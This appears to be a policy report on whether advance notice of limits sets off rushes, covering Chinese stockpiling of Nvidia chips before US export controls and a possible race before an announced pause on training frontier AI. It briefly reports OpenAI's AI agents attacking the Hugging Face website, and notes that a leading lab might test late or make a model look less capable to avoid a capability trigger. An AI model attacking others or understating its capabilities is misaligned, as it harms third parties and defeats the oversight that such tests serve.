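In an illustrative example, buyers install 80,000 chips a month, can get another 40,000 a month by hurrying, and have six months' notice. (The 80,000 is realistic. Epoch AI cites estimates that about one million Nvidia processors legally reached China in 2024, or some 83,000 a month.) The buyers put aside 6 × 40,000 = 240,000 chips, which last

240,000 / 80,000 = 3 months

If the government lifts the limit within three months, the rush of early purchases fully offsets it. If the limit lasts longer, buyers end up with fewer chips. After a year under the limit, they have received 720,000 chips since the announcement, half of the 1.44 million they would otherwise have bought.

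Advance notice left buyers with 240,000 more chips than they would have had if the government had applied the same limit on the same day without warning. If the government could have imposed the limit on the day of the announcement, giving notice also allowed six months of ordinary sales, bringing the total to 720,000 extra chips.

### What the sum leaves out

When a company's reserve of chips runs out, the chips it has already installed keep running, but it can't add more. A limit on sales will therefore first slow growth, with customers waiting for capacity and new models arriving late.

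Needs also change while the reserve lasts, and buyers find other sources. The table varies one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | How long 240,000 chips last |
|---|---|
| Buyers need 80,000 a month throughout | 3 months |
| Their needs double every year | 2.8 months |
| Smugglers and domestic chipmakers supply 20,000 a month | 4 months |
| Better software halves the number of chips they need | 6 months |

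Growing demand matters more for a large reserve than for a small one. If needs double every year, a stock meant to last twelve months runs out after about nine.

Chips also lose useful life in storage. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, past generations of AI chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years, so three months in a warehouse would use up about a sixteenth of that time. The H800s that Chinese companies bought in 2023 belong to the Hopper generation, which the institute expected to stay in frontier training throughout 2026. Even a well-kept stock of them is probably now close to the end of its usefulness for training the largest models.

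### When timing matters more than the total

The sum counts chips, but a government may care more about when someone has enough of them. Suppose the buyers in the example start from nothing, and that smugglers and domestic makers supply 20,000 chips a month once the limit applies. The table shows how many months after the announcement they reach a given number:

| Chips needed | No limit | Limit after six months' notice | Limit at once |
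|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 25 |
| 700,000 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.5 | 20 | 50 |

Announcing the limit brings a model that the government considers dangerous about three months nearer if training it takes 700,000 chips, but delays it by seven and a half months if training takes a million. With these numbers, the two effects balance at 800,000 chips. A regulator who doesn't know how much computing a dangerous capability requires can't tell whether announcing a limit will speed up its development or delay it.

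A rush before restrictions take effect is less of a worry when the aim is to keep a lead over a competitor. The computing needed to stay at the frontier keeps rising, so a brief surge helps the competitor little.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates how long the November 2026 rule on rented computing will delay Chinese firms in reaching a given amount of computing power. In its model, every additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule actually stops adds a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028, so the six months in the title would correspond to stopping roughly half of that computing. The model covers only computing power, and ChinaTalk expects the gap in AI capabilities to be narrower.

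### How Tencent made its chips last

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has talked to investors about the company's chip supply several times since 2023, and his remarks are the best public record of how long one stockpile lasted. Bloomberg reported that in November 2023, a month after the US government stopped sales of the H800, he said Tencent had been the first to order the chip and had one of the largest inventories in China. He said this was enough to develop Hunyuan, Tencent's own AI model, for "at least a couple more generations". BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023) also reported that he expected the limits to affect the company's cloud services eventually.

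In May 2025, soon after H20 sales stopped, Lau again said that Tencent could train "a few more generations" with the high-end chips it had. Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs* also reports him saying that doubling inference efficiency would be like doubling the number of chips for inference.

By November 2025 the chip shortage was affecting Tencent's customers. Lau said the company was putting its own needs ahead of renting out chips, and that its cloud revenue would otherwise be growing faster, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*. Sun, covering the same call for the Chinese business site TMTPost, reported that Tencent still had enough chips for internal use.

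A year later, Lau said the new US rule on rented computing "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

Tencent made its chips last partly by keeping them for its own use. The controls therefore also affected companies that wanted to rent chips from Tencent, so their effect in 2025 can't be judged only by whether Tencent could still train Hunyuan.

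These remarks do not show how long the H800s would have lasted alone, because Tencent could also buy H20s in 2024 and early 2025. Executives also have an incentive to tell investors that they are well supplied, so the later admissions of shortage are more credible than the earlier assurances. By 2026, however, Lau was blaming the loss of rented capacity rather than a depleted stockpile.

### The chips behind DeepSeek-V3

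DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, released in December 2024, on H800s. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post from a data-centre contractor, puts the number of chips at about 2,000. Nvidia had stopped selling the H800 to China 14 months before the release, so a company that bought new ones through official channels must have done so before sales stopped.

There seems to be no public record of when DeepSeek bought the chips. It could have acquired them later from a distributor or another company in China. Even an early purchase would not prove stockpiling, because DeepSeek may have needed the chips in 2023.

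The number of chips is more informative than the purchase date. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 116,000 H800s before sales ended. If that estimate is right, DeepSeek trained V3 on less than 2 percent of those chips. Blocking the last few weeks of deliveries in October 2023 would hardly have prevented a run that small.

### The H20s that were meant to last until 2026

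After the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Chinese industry executives told the Financial Times that they had enough Nvidia chips to develop AI without interruption until early 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*, which relayed the report, said that switching from Nvidia's chips to others would take around three months. If both figures were right, the stockpiles gave companies ample time to switch.

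The last-minute deliveries alone would not have lasted that long. Nvidia delivered at most about 380,000 H20s in the ten weeks before the limit. At the 2024 pace it would have delivered about 200,000, so the rush added at most about 180,000 chips, or a little over two months' supply. Companies began to prepare for a limit in 2024 and may have been putting chips aside throughout that year. The executives may also have meant that the chips they were already running would be enough for a while.

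### Stockpiles as a share of China's computing power

No public source counts the stockpiled chips separately, but there are estimates of everything China has. In April 2026 ChinaTalk added up purchases, smuggling, domestic production and rentals in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of an H100:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
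| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |

Legally bought stockpiles therefore made up at most about 16 percent of the total in early 2026. The real share was lower, because the 460,000 includes everything companies bought for immediate use from 2020 on. The total is a rough estimate, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

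Stocks mattered more in earlier years. ChinaTalk's figures imply that by the time the October 2023 rule applied, China had legally bought foreign chips equivalent to about 218,000 H100s. About 71 percent of that total came from A800s and H800s, which Nvidia had sold for only about a year. Huawei's main AI chips did not go into production until early 2024, so Chinese developers had few alternatives at the time.

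Converting to H100-equivalents also hides much of the H20's value. ChinaTalk counts almost 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although it considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running trained models.

Some of the "Chinese" chips in the table also depended on stockpiling. The estimate includes 650,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which need eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory each, or 5.2 million stacks in all. Most of those stacks were probably foreign ones that Chinese companies bought before the December 2024 limit. The 910C chips account for almost 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the foreign processors China had bought legally. Stockpiled memory may therefore have added more computing power than stockpiled processors.

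A country may not be using all the chips it has bought. A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from the computing that Chinese AI services and training need and also arrives at 2.8 million. It assumes that only about 20 percent of the country's chips are running at any moment. At 30 percent the result would be about 1.9 million, and at 10 percent 5.6 million, so the match between the two estimates is weak confirmation. The method also cannot show how many of the idle chips are in reserve.

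By late 2026, rented chips had become more important than old stocks. ChinaTalk's newer model estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power in November; its earlier estimate was over a third. Counting only computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, their share is about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

The Institute for Progress reached similar figures in October. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the institute's study, gives 1 million H100-equivalents of rented capacity in 2026 out of 4.6 million. The institute projected 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, or about 32 percent.

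If the November rule ended all of this renting and nothing replaced it, China would still have about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, more than it had in 2026. Without the rule, the institute projects that China would have passed 6 million in the spring of 2027. Even a perfectly effective rule would therefore delay China's growth by eight to ten months.

### The shortages of 2026

Several Chinese developers were short of computing power before the November rule. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, suspended new subscriptions in July 2026 shortly after releasing its Kimi K3 model, and in October it apologised for limiting how much customers could use an update. Engineers at Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length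 of documents its chatbot will read, to free chips for training, according to the Journal's article, which Hindustan Times republished.

Developers expect the rule to make this worse. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and a person familiar with its operations said the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas capacity. The same person said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, said developers were "worried" but not yet depressed, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The founder of an education company told the same reporters that firms building applications on existing models had noticed little effect, since few of them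 train their own.

Chip limits are one cause among several. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model. A source told Reuters that this was partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that limited capital, as well as export controls, restricts Chinese labs' access to computing. Demand for a popular model can also overwhelm a company's servers in any country.

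### Did the stockpiles hide the effect of the controls?

In 2025 a Tom's Hardware article declared that the US export controls were "backfiring" and reported that stocks would last until early 2026. On one view, verdicts like this came too early because Chinese developers were still using chips they had bought before the limits. Their good results, such as V3, were therefore weak evidence of how they would do without those chips. The shortages began to show in late 2025 and 2026, roughly when companies had expected their reserves to run low.

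On this view, Chinese chips cannot fill the gap soon. The Council on Foreign Relations modeled a case in which Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. The total computing power of Huawei's output would still fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's is growing faster.

The controls may well have taken effect late, but gaps in the rules probably explain more of the delay than stockpiles do. In ChinaTalk's April count, smuggled and rented chips provided more than three times as much computing power as all legally bought foreign chips. Companies could also buy H20s legally for over a year after losing access to the H800. If so, the controls would not have taken effect just because the stockpiles ran down, and the government had to close the gaps.

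Others argue that Chinese firms used the extra time to become less dependent on foreign chips. Alibaba and Baidu have begun training models on chips they designed themselves, according to Liu's *Alibaba and Baidu Adopt Their Own AI Chips in Major Shift* in The Information. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. In a June 2026 survey of Chinese technology executives, companies expected to spend 46 percent of their AI processor budgets on Chinese products over the following year, up from 30 percent. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China will meet 70 percent of its demand for AI chips by the end of the decade, up from 42 percent in 2025.

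A reserve makes such a change easier, because a company can keep its services running on Nvidia chips while its engineers move the software to Huawei's. But it also makes the change less urgent. In 2025 Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips despite pressure from Beijing, because domestic ones were scarce and performed worse, according to engineers and others interviewed for The Standard's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy*. Chen saw "the anxiety and the sense of urgency" setting in only in November 2026, after the rule on rentals. This suggests that access to Nvidia chips had been delaying the switch for some companies. Beijing's orders to buy Chinese chips would also have pushed companies to change, with or without a stockpile.

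The two accounts are partly compatible. Geopolitical Monitor argues that export controls both delay a Chinese alternative to American AI technology and make one inevitable. The remaining disagreement is over how good the alternative will be by the time the foreign chips are too old or too few, and how much of that progress would have happened without the controls.

### Data that could settle the question

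Companies don't publish records of when they bought and installed their chips, which would show how many each held in reserve and how quickly it used them. Epoch AI keeps an open database that uses customs and production figures to estimate where AI chips end up. It can help show how many chips reach a country, but customs data can't show whether those chips are in use or still in storage.

Counting the models trained on each type of hardware would test the claim that Chinese firms have adapted. For its study of Chinese computing, Epoch AI examined 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 percent had been trained on Western hardware. If Chinese firms have adapted, that share should fall without a slowdown in releases of large models. If they relied on stockpiles and rentals because they lacked alternatives, they should release large models less often as these run out.

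To test whether scarcity or stockpiles made Chinese developers more efficient, researchers could compare them with American developers. They could estimate how much computing each group needs to reach the same level of performance, and how fast that amount falls. If it falls equally fast in the United States, where chips are plentiful, neither scarcity nor the extra time that stockpiles provided can explain much of the Chinese improvement.

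The gap between the two countries' best models is easier to observe but harder to interpret. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. A lasting increase in the gap after 2026 would be consistent with a delayed effect of the controls. But better protection against distillation could also widen the gap, and it has arrived at almost the same time as the limit on rentals.

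In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. DeepSeek's V5 will be an early test. A strong result would show that Huawei's chips can train a leading model, but not that Huawei can keep making enough of them, since the chips may contain memory that Samsung shipped before the 2024 limit. The number of chips Huawei produces after the foreign memory runs out will be a better measure of whether it can sustain supply.

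## Would an announced pause set off a race among AI developers?

A finished AI model does not wear out as chips do, so developers who expected a pause might have even more reason to hurry than the Chinese companies that ordered H20s. Nobody has been able to test this, because no government had announced a binding pause on training frontier models by early December 2026. The arguments for and against a rush rest instead on analogies with other limits. The United States and China had so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

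### When the proposed pauses would start

The first widely known call for a pause was for one that would start immediately, which would have left developers no time to rush. In March 2023, according to Nautilus, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking developers to stop training any model more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. But the letter was only a request, and the leading labs kept training.

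*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Each failed test would trigger a pause, so nobody could know the start date beforehand.

Other proposals depend on a treaty. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause of no fixed length on the largest general models, including any that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium that borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The more detailed *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would phase in the ban, beginning with transparency measures, so developers would know about the ban long before it fully applied.

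An October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Over 50,000 people have signed the statement, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said in June 2026 that it favoured a pause if several leading labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but set no date for using them. One signatory,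 Micah Carroll of OpenAI, wanted to build the trust and infrastructure needed to act "on short notice."

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down but not stop (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The same month, a bill proposed a permanent ban (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), and more than 60 organisations and experts called for a global moratorium.

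In October, over two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years. To carry it out, chipmakers would switch from making chips that can train new models to making "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, explained the plan to Nautilus.

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for a law that would, among other things, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a series of capability levels. A company would have to show it had reliable safeguards for a level before its models could enter that level.

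| Proposal | When it would start | Notice it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At once | None |
| Alaga and Schuett | When a model fails a test | No date to prepare for |
| PauseAI and the treaty drafts | When countries have agreed | At least the length of the negotiations |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No date, tools first | Open-ended |
| Inference-only chips, October 2026 | When production of training chips stops | Probably the time needed to agree on the change and redesign chips |
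| Amodei, November 2026 | When a law applies, then after each new model | At least the time a bill spends in Congress |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | When a model reaches the next level | No date to prepare for |

Most of these notice periods are by-products of politics, and none of the proposals in the table sets one in days or months. Competition law could make them longer. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. The leading companies therefore can't safely agree in private to pause immediately. They would probably need to involve the government first, which takes time and attracts attention.

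### What critics have worried about instead

The idea of a rush before a pause is surprisingly hard to find in the debate. PauseAI's list of 13 ways a pause could go wrong does not include it, though it does include a pause that comes too late, a pause that covers only some countries, and development that goes underground.

The best-known worry about speed concerns the end of a pause. Nora Belrose, whom PauseAI quotes, argued that chips would keep improving while training stood still. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows by a factor of

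2^(10/2.5) = 16

over ten years. Developers could then use all of it at once when the pause ended. PauseAI replies that it also wants to pause the relevant hardware improvements, and that nobody should lift a pause before they know how to build safe AI.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that governments should not wait, because once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as what developers train next, and controls on use are more invasive. This is an argument against delay in general, but it also applies if developers rush to train such a model before an announced pause takes effect.

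The July 2026 letter mentions the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone, but does not cover what they might do between the announcement of a slowdown and its start. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the more detailed treaty draft, objected that the letter understated the danger. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

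Other critics think the rules would protect the companies that ask for them. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that slower development would help established companies at the expense of newcomers. Neither predicts a rush, but if they are right that a limit favours whoever is ahead, every developer has a reason to get ahead before it begins.

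### Why developers might hurry

A pause on training usually doesn't apply to existing models. The treaty draft with the 10²⁴ limit would let people keep using current AI, although many leading models took more computing than that to train. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times as much. A company that finished training a model with 10²⁶ operations the day before the ban could presumably keep it, while its competitors could use at most a hundredth as much computing to train new ones.

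Better methods would eventually close that gap. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To make up a factor of 100, competitors would need t years, where

3^t = 100, so t ≈ 4.2 years

The draft would also restrict research into better methods, which could make the advantage last longer still.

A date also makes a small delay much more expensive. Suppose a developer expects to finish a model on 1 February, and a two-year pause on training begins on 1 January. If it hurries and finishes on 31 December, it can use the model throughout the pause. If it doesn't, it has to do the last month of work after the pause ends, and finishes 25 months later than it could have. Without a pause, the same effort would gain it one month. Even if the developer gives the pause only a 10 percent chance of happening, the average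 gain from hurrying is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4 months

or more than three times the usual gain.

An announced pause could also encourage racing because it would preserve small leads. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Leads this short normally disappear quickly, but if a pause stopped everyone at the same moment, a company three months ahead would stay three months ahead until the pause ended. Its competitors would know this, and they would have to catch up before the pause began or accept their position for years.

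All of this depends on the exemption. If the law also restricted the use of models above the limit, or if developers thought a later law might, a model rushed out before the pause would be worth less. The same problem applies to the rented chips of November 2026, which a buyer could secure early and then lose.

### How much faster could they go?

AI developers are already working fast, which limits how much an announced pause could speed them up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledge that competition keeps any single lab from slowing down. A developer that is already using all its chips, power and skilled staff can do little to speed up. It can't get many more chips within a few months, and new data centres and power connections take longer.

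Even without buying more chips, a developer can speed up a training run by reassigning the ones it has. Suppose a company uses 20 percent of its chips for its next large training run, 30 percent for experiments and 50 percent to serve customers (invented figures), and the run would take five months. If the company stops its experiments and gives those chips to the run, half of its chips are training the model, and the run takes two months instead. With three months' notice of a pause, the company would finish the run in time only if it reassigned the chips.

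Computing time may not be the main obstacle for the largest companies. Under the earlier assumptions, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. But a company also needs prepared data, a tested design and people who can fix the run when it fails, and it can't produce all of these in a month unless it has already planned the run. Similarly, in 1958 the US laboratories fitted dozens of mostly small tests into the last weeks before the moratorium, but the large tests had taken much longer to prepare. A short notice period would therefore mostly help developers whose next model was nearly ready.

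Developers could also speed up by dropping limits they have set for themselves. Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier work on future models, except on safety. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety, security and monitoring, and was moving over 100 more employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company facing a deadline could reverse such decisions within days. It is unclear whether Anthropic would, but a less scrupulous competitor might, and the time saved would be taken from safety work.

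### What would happen to investment

An expected pause could slow development before it began by discouraging investment, as climate policy does with coal plants in some models. Data centres take years to repay their cost. Suppose one costs 100 and earns 30 a year for four years, or 120 in total. If a pause after the first year cut its income to 20 a year, it would earn only

30 + 3 × 20 = 90

and an investor who expected this would not build it. If income fell only to 25 a year, the total would be 105 and the project would still be worthwhile. (The example ignores interest and running costs.)

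The size of the fall depends on how much of the income comes from training. Most of the proposals would let companies keep running existing models for customers, so a data centre built for that work would lose less. It might even gain if developers that could no longer train new models focused on selling the ones they had.

The financial stakes are large, with Axios attributing about 40 percent of the US stock market's value to companies tied to AI. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips for new data centres, disagrees with Amodei and Altman's view that the industry needs to slow down. In contrast, the article cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who thinks a slowdown could help the labs financially because each new model costs so much more than the last.

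Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day Amodei asked for a speed limit and announced a delay at the company, so investors did not seem alarmed. This is weak evidence about a binding pause, though, because a broker also began recommending the shares that day and they joined an MSCI index.

Even if investors pulled back, the effect would come too late to offset a rush. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a decision not to start one would not affect computing power until then. Developers would rush using chips that are already installed.

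### Pauses that start when a model gets too capable

A pause triggered by what a model can do has no set start date for developers to race against. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power, and would let the authorities set the thresholds. A developer could still rush to build a model just below the threshold. But its competitors could keep working up to the threshold too, so a company that gets there in June instead of September gains three months, as it would in ordinary competition, rather than the full length of the pause.

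A capability limit is also hard to stop just short of. A developer can calculate the computing power for a training run in advance and stop at 99 percent of a computing limit. But PauseAI, which includes a capability limit in its own proposal, admits that nobody can easily predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A company that tried to stay just under a capability limit might cross it by accident.

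Companies have more reason to hurry if one company's failed test also stops its competitors. Suppose the leader is two months from a model that will probably fail. The companies behind it then have about two months to finish whatever they can, and the leader's progress serves as advance notice of the stop. The leader has a reason to test late or to make its model look less capable than it is.

The method of measurement therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. A company close to the threshold would have a strong incentive to choose the calculation that favored it.

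Amodei's waiting period falls between the two types of limit, because it runs from the completion of each model but the law would have a starting date. If the law imposed a 90-day wait on models finished on or after 1 July, a model finished on 15 July could not help to build its successor until 13 October. A developer that finished it 15 days earlier, on 30 June, could use it for that purpose at once, 105 days sooner. This would give developers a reason to hurry, but a much weaker one than a two-year pause would, and it would arise only once unless Congress changed the rule.

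### How a pause differs from a chip control

The chip cases are the closest evidence there is, but they differ from a pause in several ways.

| | Chips before an export control | Training before a pause |
|---|---|---|
| What people can store | Chips, which age within a few years | Finished models, which do not wear out |
| How fast supply can grow | Nvidia planned to double its daily H20 deliveries within weeks | Developers can redirect their own chips quickly, but need a run that is ready |
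| Who can cut the rush short | The US government, largely through one supplier | Each government, for the developers in its territory |
| Who can verify | The supplier and customs offices | Inspectors with access to data centres |

Buyers had to stockpile a great many chips to make much difference to China's total computing power, but a single model can be enough to defeat a pause if it has the ability the pause was meant to prevent. The number of extra models developers finished before the pause began would therefore be the wrong measure, because one hurried training run might matter more than ten ordinary ones.

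A model, however, becomes dated only when someone builds a better one, which a pause would prevent. In an unrestricted market, a model finished three months early may lose most of its value within a year. A pause makes that model more valuable. An export control doesn't do the same for stockpiled chips, because foreign companies can keep improving their chips.

Verification is easiest at chip factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that tracking or even halting the production of new AI chips is feasible because so few companies can make them, and that secret factories cannot currently produce frontier chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds that chips already sold are considerably harder to track. Monitoring what those chips do is harder still. The methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) work only on chips that inspectors have found, so they can't rule out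 training in a secret data centre.

A notice period could therefore lead to a second kind of stockpiling, in which people hide chips before inspectors arrive. It would not take many. A cluster of 8,000 H100s could perform about 10²⁶ operations in a year, a hundred times the limit in the more detailed treaty draft. Out of world computing power equivalent to 20 million H100s, that is

8,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.04%

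or one chip in 2,500. The draft would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites and use intelligence services, power data and inspections to find them. It argues that governments need to worry about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if new chips soon outnumber them.

The plan for inference-only chips has a related weakness. Once factories stop making chips that can train models, those already in use become scarce and more valuable, so a developer that expected the change would want to buy as many of them as possible beforehand. This would closely resemble the H20 orders, except that American companies could join the rush too.

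It is also harder to check when a model was finished than when goods were shipped, because the only records of a training run may be held by the company that ran it. If the law exempted models finished before 1 January, a developer could keep training into February and claim to have finished in December. An inspector arriving in March might struggle to prove otherwise.

### The companies' own pauses in 2026

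OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback) and work on its next model after its AI agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July, according to Holland & Knight. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next frontier model from November to January to improve its security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). It continued its smaller research projects and may extend the delay.

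Neither company set itself a deadline it could race to beat. OpenAI reacted to an incident, and Anthropic revealed its delay on 30 November, the last day of the month in which it had planned to start. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop a large training run for some weeks, but they don't show what it would do with three months' warning of a limit imposed by someone else.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Anthropic's delay began. Google must have trained at least most of those models before it could have known about the delay, and no rule was about to stop it from releasing more. Some critics nonetheless took the releases as a sign that competitors do not slow down when one company does.

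The US government also intervened in 2026, but to restrict releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Developers now have some reason to expect that officials will step in when a model seems dangerous. That may lead them to hurry a release or to test more carefully before they show the model to anyone, and two cases are too few to tell which.

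## Ways to announce and phase in a limit

A government that wants to cap large training runs has to decide what to announce, when the cap should start and what to do about runs already under way. Officials have faced the same choices with oil prices, building land and cigarettes. Their methods range from rules that take effect as soon as they are announced to limits announced years in advance.

### Taking effect at once

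The simplest way to prevent a rush is to make a limit take effect as soon as it is announced, but US law usually prevents agencies from doing this. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency has to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments, and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The agency can skip these steps for "good cause", meaning that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

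One recognised reason for skipping notice and comment is that notice would defeat the rule's purpose. ACUS, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, gives this as a typical case. Seidenfeld (2024), in *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, writes that lawyers traditionally understood the good cause exception to be narrow, covering little more than this case and unforeseen emergencies.

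Courts accepted the argument during the 1970s oil crisis, when the federal government controlled oil prices. A special court for such cases agreed that advance notice of a price freeze could set off a "massive rush to raise prices", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). Notice of a price increase could have led producers to hold back oil until they could charge more.

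Agencies have found it harder to persuade courts that advance notice would cause a rush when the rule isn't a price control. In 1992 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission argued that notice of stricter permit rules would make developers hurry to build environmentally damaging projects. A federal appeals court rejected this because construction projects need long planning, unlike price changes, which a company can make overnight. The commission had also offered no evidence that developers would or could rush.

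Another appeals court twice rejected a similar claim, in which officials said that announcing new asylum rules in advance would cause a surge in border crossings. The court reasoned that notice of a rule probably often causes some temporary increase in whatever the rule limits. If that were enough to justify skipping notice, agencies could nearly always skip it. The judges therefore wanted stronger evidence of a surge.

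Developers would be slower to act ahead of a limit on training runs than ahead of a price change, but faster than builders acting ahead of a limit on construction. A frontier run takes months to prepare, but a developer whose run is ready can move chips to it within days. An agency would need evidence that some developers had runs ready. The reported H20 orders of early 2025 would help show that AI companies react to expected limits, though those orders concern chips rather than training.

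Export controls avoid this problem because their statute exempts them from the notice procedure, so BIS does not have to prove to a court that buyers would stockpile. Congress could write the same exemption into a law on training runs, but it would have to do so expressly.

Agencies often issue rules without proposing them first. They did this for about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010, and claimed good cause for most of those. GAO's *Agencies Continue to Use Good Cause and Other Mechanisms* (2026) found that the practice continues.

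An agency that wrongly skips notice and comment can lose the whole rule, since courts usually strike down rules issued without it. If the agency wrongly skips only the 30-day wait, the penalty can be much smaller. Two courts only delayed such rules by 30 days. An agency can also reduce the risk by taking comments on an interim final rule and then replacing it with a final version. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2020, a final rule made this way has been hard to challenge on procedural grounds.

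### Fixing the cut-off at the announcement

On the evening of 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory. Starting a line meant destroying an embryo, and Bush did not want public money to encourage the destruction of more embryos. A line qualified only if scientists had begun creating it before 9 p.m. that evening, about when he started speaking.

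If Bush had set the cut-off for stem cell lines a month after announcing it, laboratories would have had a reason to start new lines before then. The EU's AI Act also gives providers of models released before its cut-off more time to comply, until August 2027, but companies knew the cut-off about a year ahead.

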